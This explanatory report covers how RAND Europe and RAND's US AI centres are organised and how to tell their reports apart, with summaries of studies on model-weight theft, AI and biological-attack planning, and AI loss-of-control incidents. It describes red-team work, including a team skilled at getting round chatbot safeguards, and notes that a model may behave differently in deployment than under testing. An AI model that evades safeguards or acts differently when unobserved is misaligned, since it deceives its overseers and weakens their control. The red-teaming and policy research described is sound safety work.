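# RAND Europe and RAND's US research on AI and emerging technology

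## How RAND Europe and the US AI centres are organised

The RAND Corporation is a nonprofit research organisation based in Santa Monica, California. It studies public policy, including defence, health and education, and in recent years it has built a large programme on artificial intelligence and biological threats. RAND Europe is its European arm, with offices in Cambridge, Brussels and The Hague.

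RAND Europe is a research unit of RAND with its own legal entities. The American AI centres belong to a separate unit, the Global and Emerging Risks division. The site menu on RAND's staff profile *Anu Narayanan* lists that division among seven "U.S. research divisions" and lists RAND Europe with RAND Australia under a separate heading for international divisions.

### Three legal entities and a dormant charity

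RAND Europe is much older than RAND's US AI centres. According to its anniversary history, it began thirty years earlier in a suite of rooms at Delft University of Technology, as the European-American Center for Policy Analysis. It became RAND Europe five years later, then bought a transport economics consultancy in The Hague that had a small office in Cambridge. The Cambridge office grew until RAND Europe consolidated its operations there in 2006. RAND Europe opened its Brussels office in 2008.

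Today RAND Europe consists of three nonprofit bodies, and Hans Pung heads all of them:

| Entity | Legal form | Seat | Pung's title |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Europe (UK) CIC | British community interest company | Cambridge | President |
| RAND Europe (EU) AISBL | Belgian international nonprofit association | Brussels | Secretary-General |
| Stichting RAND Europe NL | Dutch foundation | The Hague | Secretary-General |

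A community interest company is a limited company with a social purpose, and British law restricts how much of its profits and assets it may pay out. The notes to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to September 2025 list the UK company among RAND's "wholly owned or controlled subsidiaries" and describe it as the controlling party of the Belgian and Dutch bodies. CompanyTrack's *RAND EUROPE COMMUNITY INTEREST COMPANY*, a profile on a business-data site, lists RAND as its only shareholder and gives its staff as 189. RAND Europe's *Research Staff* has 142 names, not counting finance, legal or communications people, so about 200 is a reasonable estimate for RAND Europe as a whole.

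It is harder to establish who appoints the boards. In February 2025 the UK company had nine directors, according to its entry in the British company register (Companies House, *RAND EUROPE COMMUNITY INTEREST COMPANY*). Three worked for RAND Europe: Pung, the finance director Kerin Sequeira and the research group director Christian van Stolk. Three came from universities: Carol Black, David Good and David Howarth. The other three were US-based RAND executives: Andrew Hoehn, senior vice president for research and analysis, Eric Peltz, senior vice president for finance and operations, and Michael Januzik, a financial director. The US-based executives were thus a minority, but they and RAND Europe's own managers together held six of the nine seats.

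The register lists the directors' names and dates but not who chose them. The rules for appointing directors would be in the company's articles of association. Judging by the dates, some seats seem to go with senior jobs at RAND. Michael Rich, then RAND's chief executive, left the board on 26 June 2020, and Peltz joined the same day. Januzik joined in January 2017, on the day another US-based director, Richard Fallon, stepped down. According to the Companies House filing history, Krishna Kumar, RAND's vice president for international work, left in July 2023 and Hoehn joined that December. Whatever the articles provide, the Companies Act 2006 lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority vote, so RAND, as the only shareholder, can remove any of them.

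There is less information about Brussels and The Hague. RAND's accounts state that the UK company controls a Dutch foundation but do not explain how. Dutch foundations have no shareholders, so the control must rest on something other than ownership, perhaps a right to choose the board.

RAND Europe also has an advisory board of nine outsiders. They give strategic advice to the leadership, according to RAND Europe's *Impact and Innovation Board*, which does not mention any power to direct the organisation. One member, the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, also sits on RAND's board of trustees.

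The English charity register also lists RAND Europe UK Limited, a separate company that does no visible research. It had no income in the five years to September 2025 and spent £33 in the last of them, according to Open Charities' *RAND EUROPE UK LIMITED*, which also reproduces the charity's statement that it is considering ways to donate its funds. The Charity Commission's *Trustees RAND EUROPE UK LIMITED* lists four people, Hoehn, Januzik, Pung and Sequeira, all of whom were also directors of the UK research company in 2025. Both companies have the same Cambridge address. RAND is also the controlling party of the charity, according to Endole, another business-data site, so the two are sister companies.

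The names are confusing because both companies have been renamed. The charity's company dates from December 2000 and was first called RAND Europe, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for RAND EUROPE UK LTD*. The research company started in 1992, spent nine years as HCG UK Limited (evidently the Cambridge outpost of the consultancy in The Hague) and became RAND Europe Cambridge Limited in 2002. In June 2012 both companies changed their names within three days of each other, and the research company took its current name. The timing suggests a single reorganisation, although the register entries do not show what work or money moved between them. A community interest company cannot be a charity under British law, which may be why RAND has kept the charity as a separate company.

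### The American division and its centres

The American side took its present shape under Jason Matheny. He succeeded Rich as RAND's sixth president and chief executive on 5 July 2022, as RAND (2022) had announced a month earlier. He came from the White House, where he had led policy on technology and national security. Before that, he was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and ran the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which develops technology for the US intelligence agencies. *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), a note in the records of the US Congress, also mentions work for Oxford University and the World Bank. RAND's *Leadership*, parts of which date from July 2026, still lists him as president and chief executive, and he also sits on the board of trustees.

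About a year into the job, Matheny told Schneider in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* that RAND had as much unconstrained money in absolute terms as in its famous early years, or perhaps more. He credited foundations and some unusually ambitious studies for clients such as the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. RAND was then recruiting for a Technology and Security Policy Fellowship. Fellows could choose how to spend about 80 per cent of their time and spent the rest on analysis for policymakers.

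RAND houses this kind of work in its Global and Emerging Risks division, which it says covers AI, biological threats, a changing climate and strategic competition between states. That description gives no founding date for the division, and the fellowship shows only that part of the programme was under way by mid-2023.

The division's first two centres were the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) and the Meselson Center. TASP studied how technologies with both civilian and military uses, especially AI and biotechnology, change global competition and the threats countries face. The Meselson Center worked on reducing the risks from biological threats and emerging technologies. RAND's 2025 job advertisement *Technical AI Policy Research Scientist* listed the EU and UK governments, along with the White House, among the users of TASP's research.

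On 1 October 2025 the two centres merged into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, or CAST. In the newsletter announcing the merger, RAND explained that the new centre would unite policy analysis with technical expertise. The overlap between the old remits suggests a more concrete reason, though RAND did not give it. Both centres covered biotechnology, so a study of AI models that could help someone make a pathogen would have fitted in either.

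CAST's subjects, as RAND sets them out, include:

- the security of advanced AI systems and their abilities in cyberattack,
- the computing power and electricity that AI needs,
- the misuse of AI in biology,
- protection against catastrophic outbreaks,
- "mirror life", a possible form of life built from mirror-image molecules that could endanger people, animals and plants.

CAST also runs Canary, a project with the AI-testing organisation METR to evaluate the risks of frontier models, and is developing "AI analysts" to do some of its own research. Sella Nevo directs the centre. RAND's interview *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) describes the centre's purpose as providing evidence-based insight where new technologies meet national security. According to RAND's *Staff*, Bill Zito is associate director and head of AI policy under Nevo, Erich Devendorf leads AI security, Steph Guerra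 leads the work on AI and biology, and Henry Willis leads biorisk and resilience.

Besides CAST, the division's centres include the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, directed by Joel Predd. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Other centres study China, American grand strategy, forecasting and the long-term future.

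Jim Mitre, the division's previous head, became RAND's senior vice president and chief research officer on 12 January 2026 (RAND, 2026). Matan Chorev, who had joined RAND a year earlier as the division's deputy director, succeeded him as head on 12 March (RAND, *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026). Hila Levy is associate director (RAND, *Hila Levy*).

### RAND Europe's own technology work

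RAND Europe has its own technology researchers and presents their work through the Frontiers of Technology Hub, which is one of its "centres and initiatives" and not a separate legal entity. According to RAND Europe's *Frontiers of Technology Hub*, the Hub concentrates on AI, biotechnology and quantum technology, after earlier work on technologies such as 5G, blockchain and wearable devices. It studies each technology's uses, oversight and likely development, and what happens when technologies converge. Its methods include literature reviews, interviews, serious games (structured exercises in which players work through a policy problem) and future scenarios.

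The Hub's page features two leaders. Sana Zakaria is director, emerging technology and resilience. Salil Gunashekar is a deputy director in "Science and Emerging Technology" and also runs an observatory on quantum technology. The two titles may refer to the same team or to different ones.

The Hub's work overlaps considerably with CAST's. Its recent projects include one on mirror life and another on biosecurity under uncertain AI futures, and its 2026 publications cover European computing power and AI agents in cyberattacks. CAST has a research area for nearly all of these topics, so a report's subject is a poor guide to which unit produced it. One project, a risk index for AI tools in biology, appears both on the Hub's page and in the newsletter that presented the work of TASP and the Meselson Center.

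Defence and security is a separate group within RAND Europe. James Black is its deputy director and also European lead for space.

### Who reports to whom

The US reporting line is fairly clear. CAST's section heads work under Nevo, whose centre is part of Chorev's division. The head of that division reports to RAND's senior vice president for research and analysis, according to an advertisement for the job, *Vice President and Director, Global and Emerging Risks Research Division*, which offered a five-year term. Hoehn was the senior vice president for research and analysis, but that title no longer appears among RAND's senior executives, and Mitre's post looks like its successor. Matheny and the trustees are above Mitre.

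These divisions affect people's daily work less than an organisation chart would suggest. Most RAND researchers pick their own projects, Matheny told Schneider, and someone who leads a team on one study may work for a member of that team on the next. CAST draws researchers from throughout RAND and recruits for posts in Europe as well as the United States.

Zakaria, Gunashekar and Black work for RAND Europe, which Pung runs. Pung answers to the UK company's board and, through it, to RAND, which owns the company. The published structure does not give Chorev authority over RAND Europe's researchers, or Pung authority over CAST's.

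Pung answers to the board, but RAND has not said publicly which executive, if any, now supervises him from day to day. RAND's announcement of Mitre's appointment limits Mitre's remit to the "U.S.-based research enterprise", which would exclude RAND Europe. Hoehn's remit may have been wider. In February 2025 he was a director of RAND Europe's UK company and held the post to which the head of Global and Emerging Risks reported, so the two units then shared at least one senior executive below Matheny.

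## Which reports are American and which are European

People confuse RAND's American and European reports mainly because RAND publishes both in the same form. In 2024 two British ministries commissioned a study of military AI, *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, from RAND Europe. RAND's recommended citation for the study, by Black, Eken and colleagues (2024), gives the publisher as "Santa Monica, CA: RAND Corporation", and its number, RRA3295-1, has the same form as the numbers of the US centres' reports. A reader who sees the study cited in a footnote therefore can't tell that it came from RAND Europe.

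### Four clues in the front matter

A report's front matter is more helpful. These pages name the publisher, the unit that did the research and the source of the money. They usually come first, though RAND sometimes prints them at the back of a short report. There are four things to look for, starting with the most useful:

1. The unit. Many reports name the division and centre that did the work, which answers the question directly.
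2. The funding statement. The US centres often pay for AI research out of gifts, while RAND Europe often works for a client such as a ministry. US divisions have government clients too, so the money can support a conclusion but cannot settle it.
3. The authors' affiliations. "RAND Europe" is informative. "RAND" alone is less so, because RAND Europe is part of RAND.
4. The place of publication. RAND Europe's reports often add Cambridge to Santa Monica, but Santa Monica appears on both kinds of report.

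### Protecting model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in May 2024, is clearly an American report. Its front matter lists Santa Monica as the place of publication and the Meselson Center, part of the Global and Emerging Risks division, as the unit that did the work. Gifts from RAND supporters paid for it. Five of the six authors worked for RAND, including Sella Nevo, who now directs CAST. The sixth, Dan Lahav, worked for the security company Pattern Labs.

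Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Nevo's team focused on weights because stealing them spares an attacker nearly all the expense of building a model. They cite estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design because they fill terabytes of storage, while an engineer could memorize the design.

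The team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four were independent experts who had worked at such companies. The rest were six government security specialists, six from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. More than half therefore had experience working at AI companies, which helped in judging which defences are practical, although current staff also have an interest in what outsiders expect of their employers.

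The team used the interviews and published sources to list 38 routes by which someone could steal weights, including attacks on software and supply chains, physical intrusion and the recruitment of employees. It normally included a route if it found evidence that the route had worked in a real attack on some digital system. It also included routes that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and a few that several experts knew from attacks with no public record.

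The experts then estimated how feasible each route would be for five classes of attacker, and discussed the estimates in workshops. The published scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, so the scores are informed judgement and not measurement. The same five classes underlie the report's five security levels. Each level is a set of defences that would probably stop one class of attacker:

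- Level 1: amateurs
- Level 2: professionals looking for easy opportunities
- Level 3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- Level 4: routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies and similar institutions
- Level 5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends this scheme to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Nevo and Henry Alexander Bradley, who had both worked on the first report, also co-wrote this one, and its front matter names CAST, the Meselson Center's successor. It lists 44 routes of attack and defines five more levels, which a company would add to its protection for weights. According to the report, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen technique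 could therefore save a rival years of work.

Techniques are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The experts rated attacks through people as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. As their main defence, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose dividing up knowledge so that few employees know a whole technique. Their first two levels amount to ordinary good practice. The top two could restrict researchers' travel and communication, and a company might need government help to reach them.

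### Chatbots and plans for biological attacks

RAND's red-team study of AI and biological weapons is harder to place. (A red team is a group that plays the attacker.) Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest published their method in 2023 and their results in January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, the final report, does not name a centre as its home. The study's entry in Policy Commons, a document database, lists the Global and Emerging Risks division and the Acquisition and Technology Policy Program, but neither TASP nor the Meselson Center.

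According to the acknowledgements, the programme belongs to another US division, the National Security Research Division, whose staff oversaw quality checks on the study. Jeff Alstott, then director of TASP, oversaw the portfolio of projects that included it. Jim Mitre, then head of Global and Emerging Risks, reviewed the study, and gifts and RAND's operating income paid for it. The study is therefore American and closer to TASP than to the Meselson Center, though its text does not describe it as a TASP report.

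Guest's biography in the report reads "AI policy fellow at the RAND Corporation". It does not mention RAND Europe or where Guest was based. Even if Guest had worked in Cambridge, the report would still count as American, because American managers oversaw and reviewed the work.

The study tested whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, helped people plan a biological attack more than the internet alone did. Twelve teams of three researchers played the attackers in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two models, called A and B in the report. Teams were assigned at random. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

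Eight judges, four for biology and four for security, scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans independently, then met for two days to hear the reasons behind the highest and lowest scores, and then scored the plans again. A plan's viability was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), which penalises a plan that is strong in one and very weak in the other. Scores of 9 and 1 give 3, whereas an ordinary average would give 5.

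| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average the teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than those without one. The p-value was 0.64, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so chance could easily explain the difference. No plan reached the satisfactory range, which began at 7.

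With only twelve teams, this is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The reported statistics imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the data would fit a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model.

The results of three extra teams, all with a model, support that view. Two of the teams knew little about biology or chatbots and scored only 2.12 and 1.25. The third was expert at getting round chatbots' safeguards and had the highest score, 5.24, but the researchers attributed this to its members' reading rather than the model. The judges also never discussed its plan at their meeting, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the team behind the best team with model A.

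The result applies to the models and safeguards of summer 2023. Model A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. The study covered only planning, not laboratory work, and did not measure how far the models were from being useful to an attacker.

### Later evidence on the same question

Other researchers were less reassuring in an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. They concluded from preliminary evaluations that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons, but described the evidence as limited and contested.

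That December RAND itself published a paper that came to the opposite conclusion from its red-team study. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) held dialogues with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. They concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user in developing biological weapons. They mainly disagree with safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and cannot easily write down. Those assessments reason that if a novice needs such skill, a chatbot's instructions should not be enough. Brent and McKelvey argue that a model can put the elements of success into words, and that poor benchmarks give false reassurance.

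The two RAND papers can both be right because they tested models of different generations and measured different things. A dialogue can show that a model's answers are accurate, but not how much better someone does with the model than with the internet, or whether a beginner could follow the instructions in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues tested 153 novices in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This counts against the idea that good written instructions can replace practice, at least for novices. The trial doesn't show how much a model would help someone with training.

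The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the same month, instead cited controlled studies and new benchmarks suggesting that AI can help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, and called for larger studies to confirm this. Most likely, models had become much more knowledgeable by 2025 while novices still struggled with practical work. RAND's null result is now mainly of historical interest, and even the models in the novice trial are more than a year old.

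### Military AI for the British government

The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence AI & Autonomy Unit and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office jointly commissioned RAND Europe's military study in March 2024. Its first author, James Black, works for RAND Europe. These details suggest that the study is European, although its citation lists Santa Monica.

The ministries wanted a first look at how military AI could affect relations between states, since most earlier research dealt with the battlefield or with civilian matters. The project lasted one month. According to RAND's project page, *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, the team reviewed about 200 sources from a longlist of 1,500 and interviewed more than 50 people from governments, the UN, NATO, defence and AI companies, universities and other organisations. The team revised its framework with the two ministries.

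One of the main findings was how uncertain the effects of AI are. Black and colleagues offered a first ranking of the issues and advised the government to revise it as evidence improves. The most serious risks on their list were:

- fake or manipulated information that distorts military decisions in a crisis,
- new capabilities for armed groups, including biological weapons in the worst case,
- changes in the balance between attack and defence that make escalation more likely or weaken nuclear deterrence,
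- catastrophic safety and security failures from any future AGI.

The team also thought debate about military AI focused too much on autonomous weapons and AGI, and too little on opportunities and long-term consequences. They recommended that countries adopt AI responsibly in their own forces, limit its military use by terrorists and hostile states, and try to shape international rules.

The US centres also study biological weapons and AGI, but their studies are quite different. Black's team quickly surveyed a wide field for officials who planned further work, while each of the American reports on model weights and chatbots covers one narrow question in detail.

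### Rating specialised biological tools

The test gives a mixed result for the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools, which covers specialised AI models trained on biological data, for example to design proteins. RAND produced the Index with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Each organisation supplied three of the six researchers, and RAND's three included Sana Zakaria. When Zakaria presented the work in January 2026, the stated affiliation was RAND Europe (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). RAND's newsletter for TASP and the Meselson Center also featured the Index but did not mention RAND Europe. The page for a follow-up project, RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, describes the Index only as "prior RAND work".

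The Index can reasonably be called a RAND Europe work, since a RAND Europe researcher helped produce it and presents it to the public. But it is not exclusively RAND Europe's, so "RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience" is the safer attribution.

The researchers first defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of a pathogen's properties. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and chose 57 that represented the most advanced capabilities. Most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research. The researchers rated each one on its misuse-relevant capability (what it could do for someone with harmful aims) and on its maturity and availability (how well developed it was and how easily people could get it). Availability matters because a developer can keep a powerful tool away from most people. Google DeepMind, for instance,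 restricts its AlphaProteo model to selected researchers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A composite of the two ratings determined each tool's result. Thirteen tools, nearly a quarter of the shortlist, were red, which means the researchers recommend action to reduce the risk. Fifteen were amber and need a case-by-case review. The other 29 need no immediate action. These proportions apply only to the shortlist of advanced tools, not to biological AI tools in general.

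More than 60 per cent of the red tools are open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 61.5 per cent for what is evidently the same group, or eight of the 13. The defences in *Securing AI Model Weights* would come too late for those eight. That report excludes models that are already public, because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another.

Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index does not disclose which tools it rated. A public list of the most dangerous tools could help people who want to cause harm, but without one outsiders cannot check individual ratings. The ratings are also assessments of what the tools could do, made without experiments to measure how much a real user would gain. Zakaria presents the Index as a way to choose which tools need deeper testing.

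This is the main difference from the red-team study, which measured what people achieved with two chatbots. Those chatbots did not improve attack plans in 2023, but that is no evidence that a specialised biological tool is safe. A red rating also doesn't show that chatbots are dangerous.

The two kinds of AI also need different safeguards. A chatbot can refuse a request, as model A often did. Zakaria argues that safety rules built around refusals and content filters do not suit tools that work directly on genetic sequences and protein structures. Many of these tools also need little computing power, so export controls on advanced chips may not restrict them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

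Specialised tools can be difficult to use. Zakaria warns that connecting them to general-purpose AI may remove some of that difficulty, because the AI could do the planning and run the tools automatically. The red-team study did not test this combination, and the Index rates tools one at a time.

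## Joint projects and shared staff

RAND Europe publishes research by CAST staff, and the two organize expert meetings and write reports together. A few researchers have had roles at both. The front-matter test can therefore give two correct answers for the same report.

### A RAND Europe report from CAST

*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, by Negele, Juijn and colleagues, is the hardest report to assign. RAND published it in December 2025 with the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. RAND Europe's name is at the top of the report's pages. When Negele and colleagues reposted the report in May 2026, they described it as "originally published as a RAND Europe report".

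According to the preface, however, the research took place within CAST. Three of the eleven authors, Maximilian Negele, Afek Shamir and Lisa Soder, list CAST as an affiliation. Four work for the Centre for Future Generations and four for universities or research institutes. None lists RAND Europe, but the contact address for Negele, the lead RAND author, ends in "randeurope.org", and the authors thank Henri van Soest and James Black of RAND Europe for a detailed review.

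In July 2025, Shamir and Negele (2025) advised the European Commission on computing power in *Response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act call for evidence*. They wrote as "RAND Europe", which also appears in the title, but did the work within TASP, CAST's predecessor. In December, the same two authors appeared under CAST. They thanked van Soest and Black as reviewers both times, in July as "our RAND Europe reviewers".

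In late 2024 RAND Europe and TASP jointly advertised for AI policy analysts in Brussels, Cambridge or Rotterdam. The advertisement described TASP as a centre that "spans RAND Europe and RAND US". In February 2026 RAND Europe (2026) advertised for someone to lead its frontier AI policy team in Europe, from any of its three offices. The new leader would work closely with RAND US colleagues in CAST and plan strategy, goals and fundraising with the senior leaders of both CAST and RAND Europe.

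The two descriptions do not quite match, since the earlier one presents the centre as transatlantic and the later one presents CAST's people as American colleagues. RAND Europe did not say to whom the new leader would report. *Senior Research Analyst/Research Analyst (Frontier AI policy)*, a RAND Europe advertisement for a post in Cambridge, states no link to CAST and refers only to "RAND's research on frontier AI".

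Most likely, RAND Europe employs the European team and CAST helps to direct its research. That would explain why the AGI report carries both labels, since RAND Europe would have published work that its own staff did within CAST's research programme.

### What the AGI report found

Negele and colleagues asked how soon AGI might arrive, how it would change the balance of power and whether Europe is ready for it. They based their answers on a narrative review, in which researchers select and interpret sources instead of pooling results statistically. Between July and November 2025 they read about 300 papers, reports and industry analyses, mostly from the previous five years, and stopped when further searches added little. The core review covered only sources in English, which is a limitation for a study of Europe.

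To estimate when AGI might arrive, the team first compared existing forecasts from expert surveys, forecasting platforms and quantitative models. They then looked for bottlenecks that would make those forecasts implausible. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about fivefold a year, training data 3.6-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. The team found no sign of a sharp slowdown before 2030 and concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. They presented this as one plausible scenario, not a precise forecast.

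That window dates from late 2025, and some prominent forecasts have moved closer since. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reported that Legg, another founder, put the chance at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent. Both forecasts come from one AI company, and their definitions differ from the report's. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is a higher bar than doing most economically useful work. Even so, the words "or even earlier" deserve more weight now than when the report came out.

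The authors expect AGI to give large economic and military advantages to whoever uses it well. States might race to build it, or try to hold rivals back with export controls and cyberattacks. They judged Europe's readiness on three counts:

- **Awareness.** European governments often depend on outsiders for information about the most advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute is an exception, and the EU's AI Office has a narrow mandate and a small budget.
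- **Competitive position.** European models were six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones. Europe had about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, against roughly 75 per cent for the United States, and EU start-ups attracted 6 per cent of venture funding for AI.
- **Strategy.** The EU's AI programmes are short of money and scattered among departments and member states. Many of the relevant powers, such as defence and intelligence, belong to national governments.

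Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and because foreign AI companies want access to the European market. Negele and colleagues doubt that Europe could use this leverage freely, because doing so would strain relations with its allies.

Their main recommendation is that the president of the European Commission should commission an "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister. A politically powerful and technically credible figure would lead a strong team and finish within months. The team would work out how Europe could gain from AGI without losing its sovereignty, prepare its societies for rapid change and help keep the world stable.

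The report's recommendation of another report could be criticised for delaying action, especially if time is short. The report's justification is that Europe could make a serious mistake either by investing too early or by failing to secure access to systems it needs. Events have since strengthened the concern about access. According to *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (Jahangir, 2026), the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, in June 2026 to restrict its most advanced models for users outside the United States. Europe's dependence on American AI can therefore cause problems well before people agree that AGI has arrived.

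### The Paris workshop and the Risk Index Observatory

According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, RAND Europe and, on the US side, Global and Emerging Risks jointly organised a 2025 workshop on AI and biosecurity. Their partner was the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that also works on biological threats. About 25 experts from government, industry and research met alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. They filled in questionnaires beforehand and then held three sessions, covering risk thresholds and safeguards, research priorities, and ways to share resources and good practice.

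The participants wanted to replace broad hypothetical scenarios with specific, measurable signs of risk. They strongly supported "if-then" rules, which tie a trigger to a response agreed in advance. For example, if a model passes a test of biological skill, its developer might have to restrict access. They also proposed eight actions, including international safety standards, controlled testing environments and flexible "coalitions of the willing" among governments and other bodies. Most of the eight are general, and a meeting of 25 people can't show which would work. The if-then rules are the most concrete idea, but they need reliable measurements, which the participants said were still lacking.

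The Risk Index Observatory is meant to supply some of those measurements. It builds on the Global Risk Index, which rated AI-enabled biological tools at a single point in time, but RAND plans to update the Observatory continuously. Software would search the web for new tools, and a specialised language model would use their technical descriptions to select the ones experts should review. Only trusted governments would see the detailed assessments. The public would see summaries, so outsiders would still have difficulty checking individual ratings, as they do with the Index.

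RAND also plans a calculator for developers of such tools. They would enter a model's characteristics and how they plan to release it, then receive a risk estimate and suggested voluntary safeguards. RAND stresses that the result would not be a safety certificate. The estimate would depend on honest answers, so the calculator is more likely to help careful developers than to stop reckless ones.

It is unclear which unit runs the Observatory. RAND describes it as a RAND project and names seven "additional team members" without their units: Allison Berke, Eva Coringrato, Moritz Hanke, Russell Hanson, Sascha Ishikawa, Conrad Kunadu and James Liu. Only Coringrato has a visible connection to RAND Europe. Coringrato was first author of a 2026 study of public trust in science, published by the Wellcome Trust and included in the publication list of Alec Ross, a colleague at RAND. Wellcome is a recent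 client of RAND Europe's technology hub, so Coringrato probably works for RAND Europe. The Observatory continues a project in which RAND Europe took part, but its team list does not show that the two units run it jointly.

### Crisis exercises with three governments

RAND Europe ran table-top exercises for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France under a joint programme with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND published the results on 1 July 2026 as *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Sana Zakaria was also one of the four authors.

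The exercises used RAND's "Day After" method, in which players deal with a crisis that has already begun and then consider what their governments should have prepared. The US division's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI also used this method for RAND's own AGI exercises in 2025, so the method alone doesn't show which RAND unit ran an exercise.

In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials could at first put pressure on its developer, but they lost that option in the second turn because a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, which anyone could download.

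The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They could not independently judge the model and had to rely on its developer's account. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. Afterwards, they wanted thresholds for declaring a crisis, their own technical experts, and reviews of how exposed vital systems were to attack. They thought specific advice for the organisations most at risk was more useful than broad public warnings.

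Some of these results follow from the scenario's design. It made the developer a national champion and left the government without reliable tests, so it is unsurprising that officials found both conditions awkward. The long argument over what counted as a crisis is more informative, because the players could have settled it quickly.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had warned of the same gap in an earlier RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They studied cases in which people can no longer adequately constrain a general-purpose AI that acts on its own. They found that governments and developers had no common way to recognise such an incident and that there were no clear thresholds for an emergency response. Tests before release may not help enough, because a model can behave differently in use.

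Somani and colleagues recommended a shared definition, protocols for raising the alarm, whistleblower protection and rapid containment measures. They also advised governments to better protect model weights and algorithmic techniques, the subjects of the American security reports by Nevo's team and its successors. The exercises give some support to the call for thresholds, although they involved criminals misusing AI rather than an AI out of control. That support is also not fully independent, because van Soest and Zakaria worked on both projects.

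Those two names show that RAND Europe staff took part in the loss of control report, but not that RAND Europe led it. They are listed last of seven authors, and neither the report's summary nor its citation names a unit. The summary's British spelling is weak evidence for RAND Europe. It is safest to attribute the report simply to RAND, with RAND Europe staff among the authors.

### AI agents and European computing power

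Two reports from mid-2026 are also hard to attribute. RAND Europe lists both among the recent publications of its Frontiers of Technology Hub. This is weak evidence that RAND Europe did the research, because the hub also lists the AGI report among its projects, and CAST did the research for that report.

The report on AI agents in cyberattacks developed from a trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND to find out how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. For *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 people hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half of them could use leading chatbots.

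In general, the difference between participants with and without AI was too small to rule out chance. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed to complete the two harder attacks, with or without AI. The models' safeguards also hindered the participants with AI, half of whom had at least one request refused.

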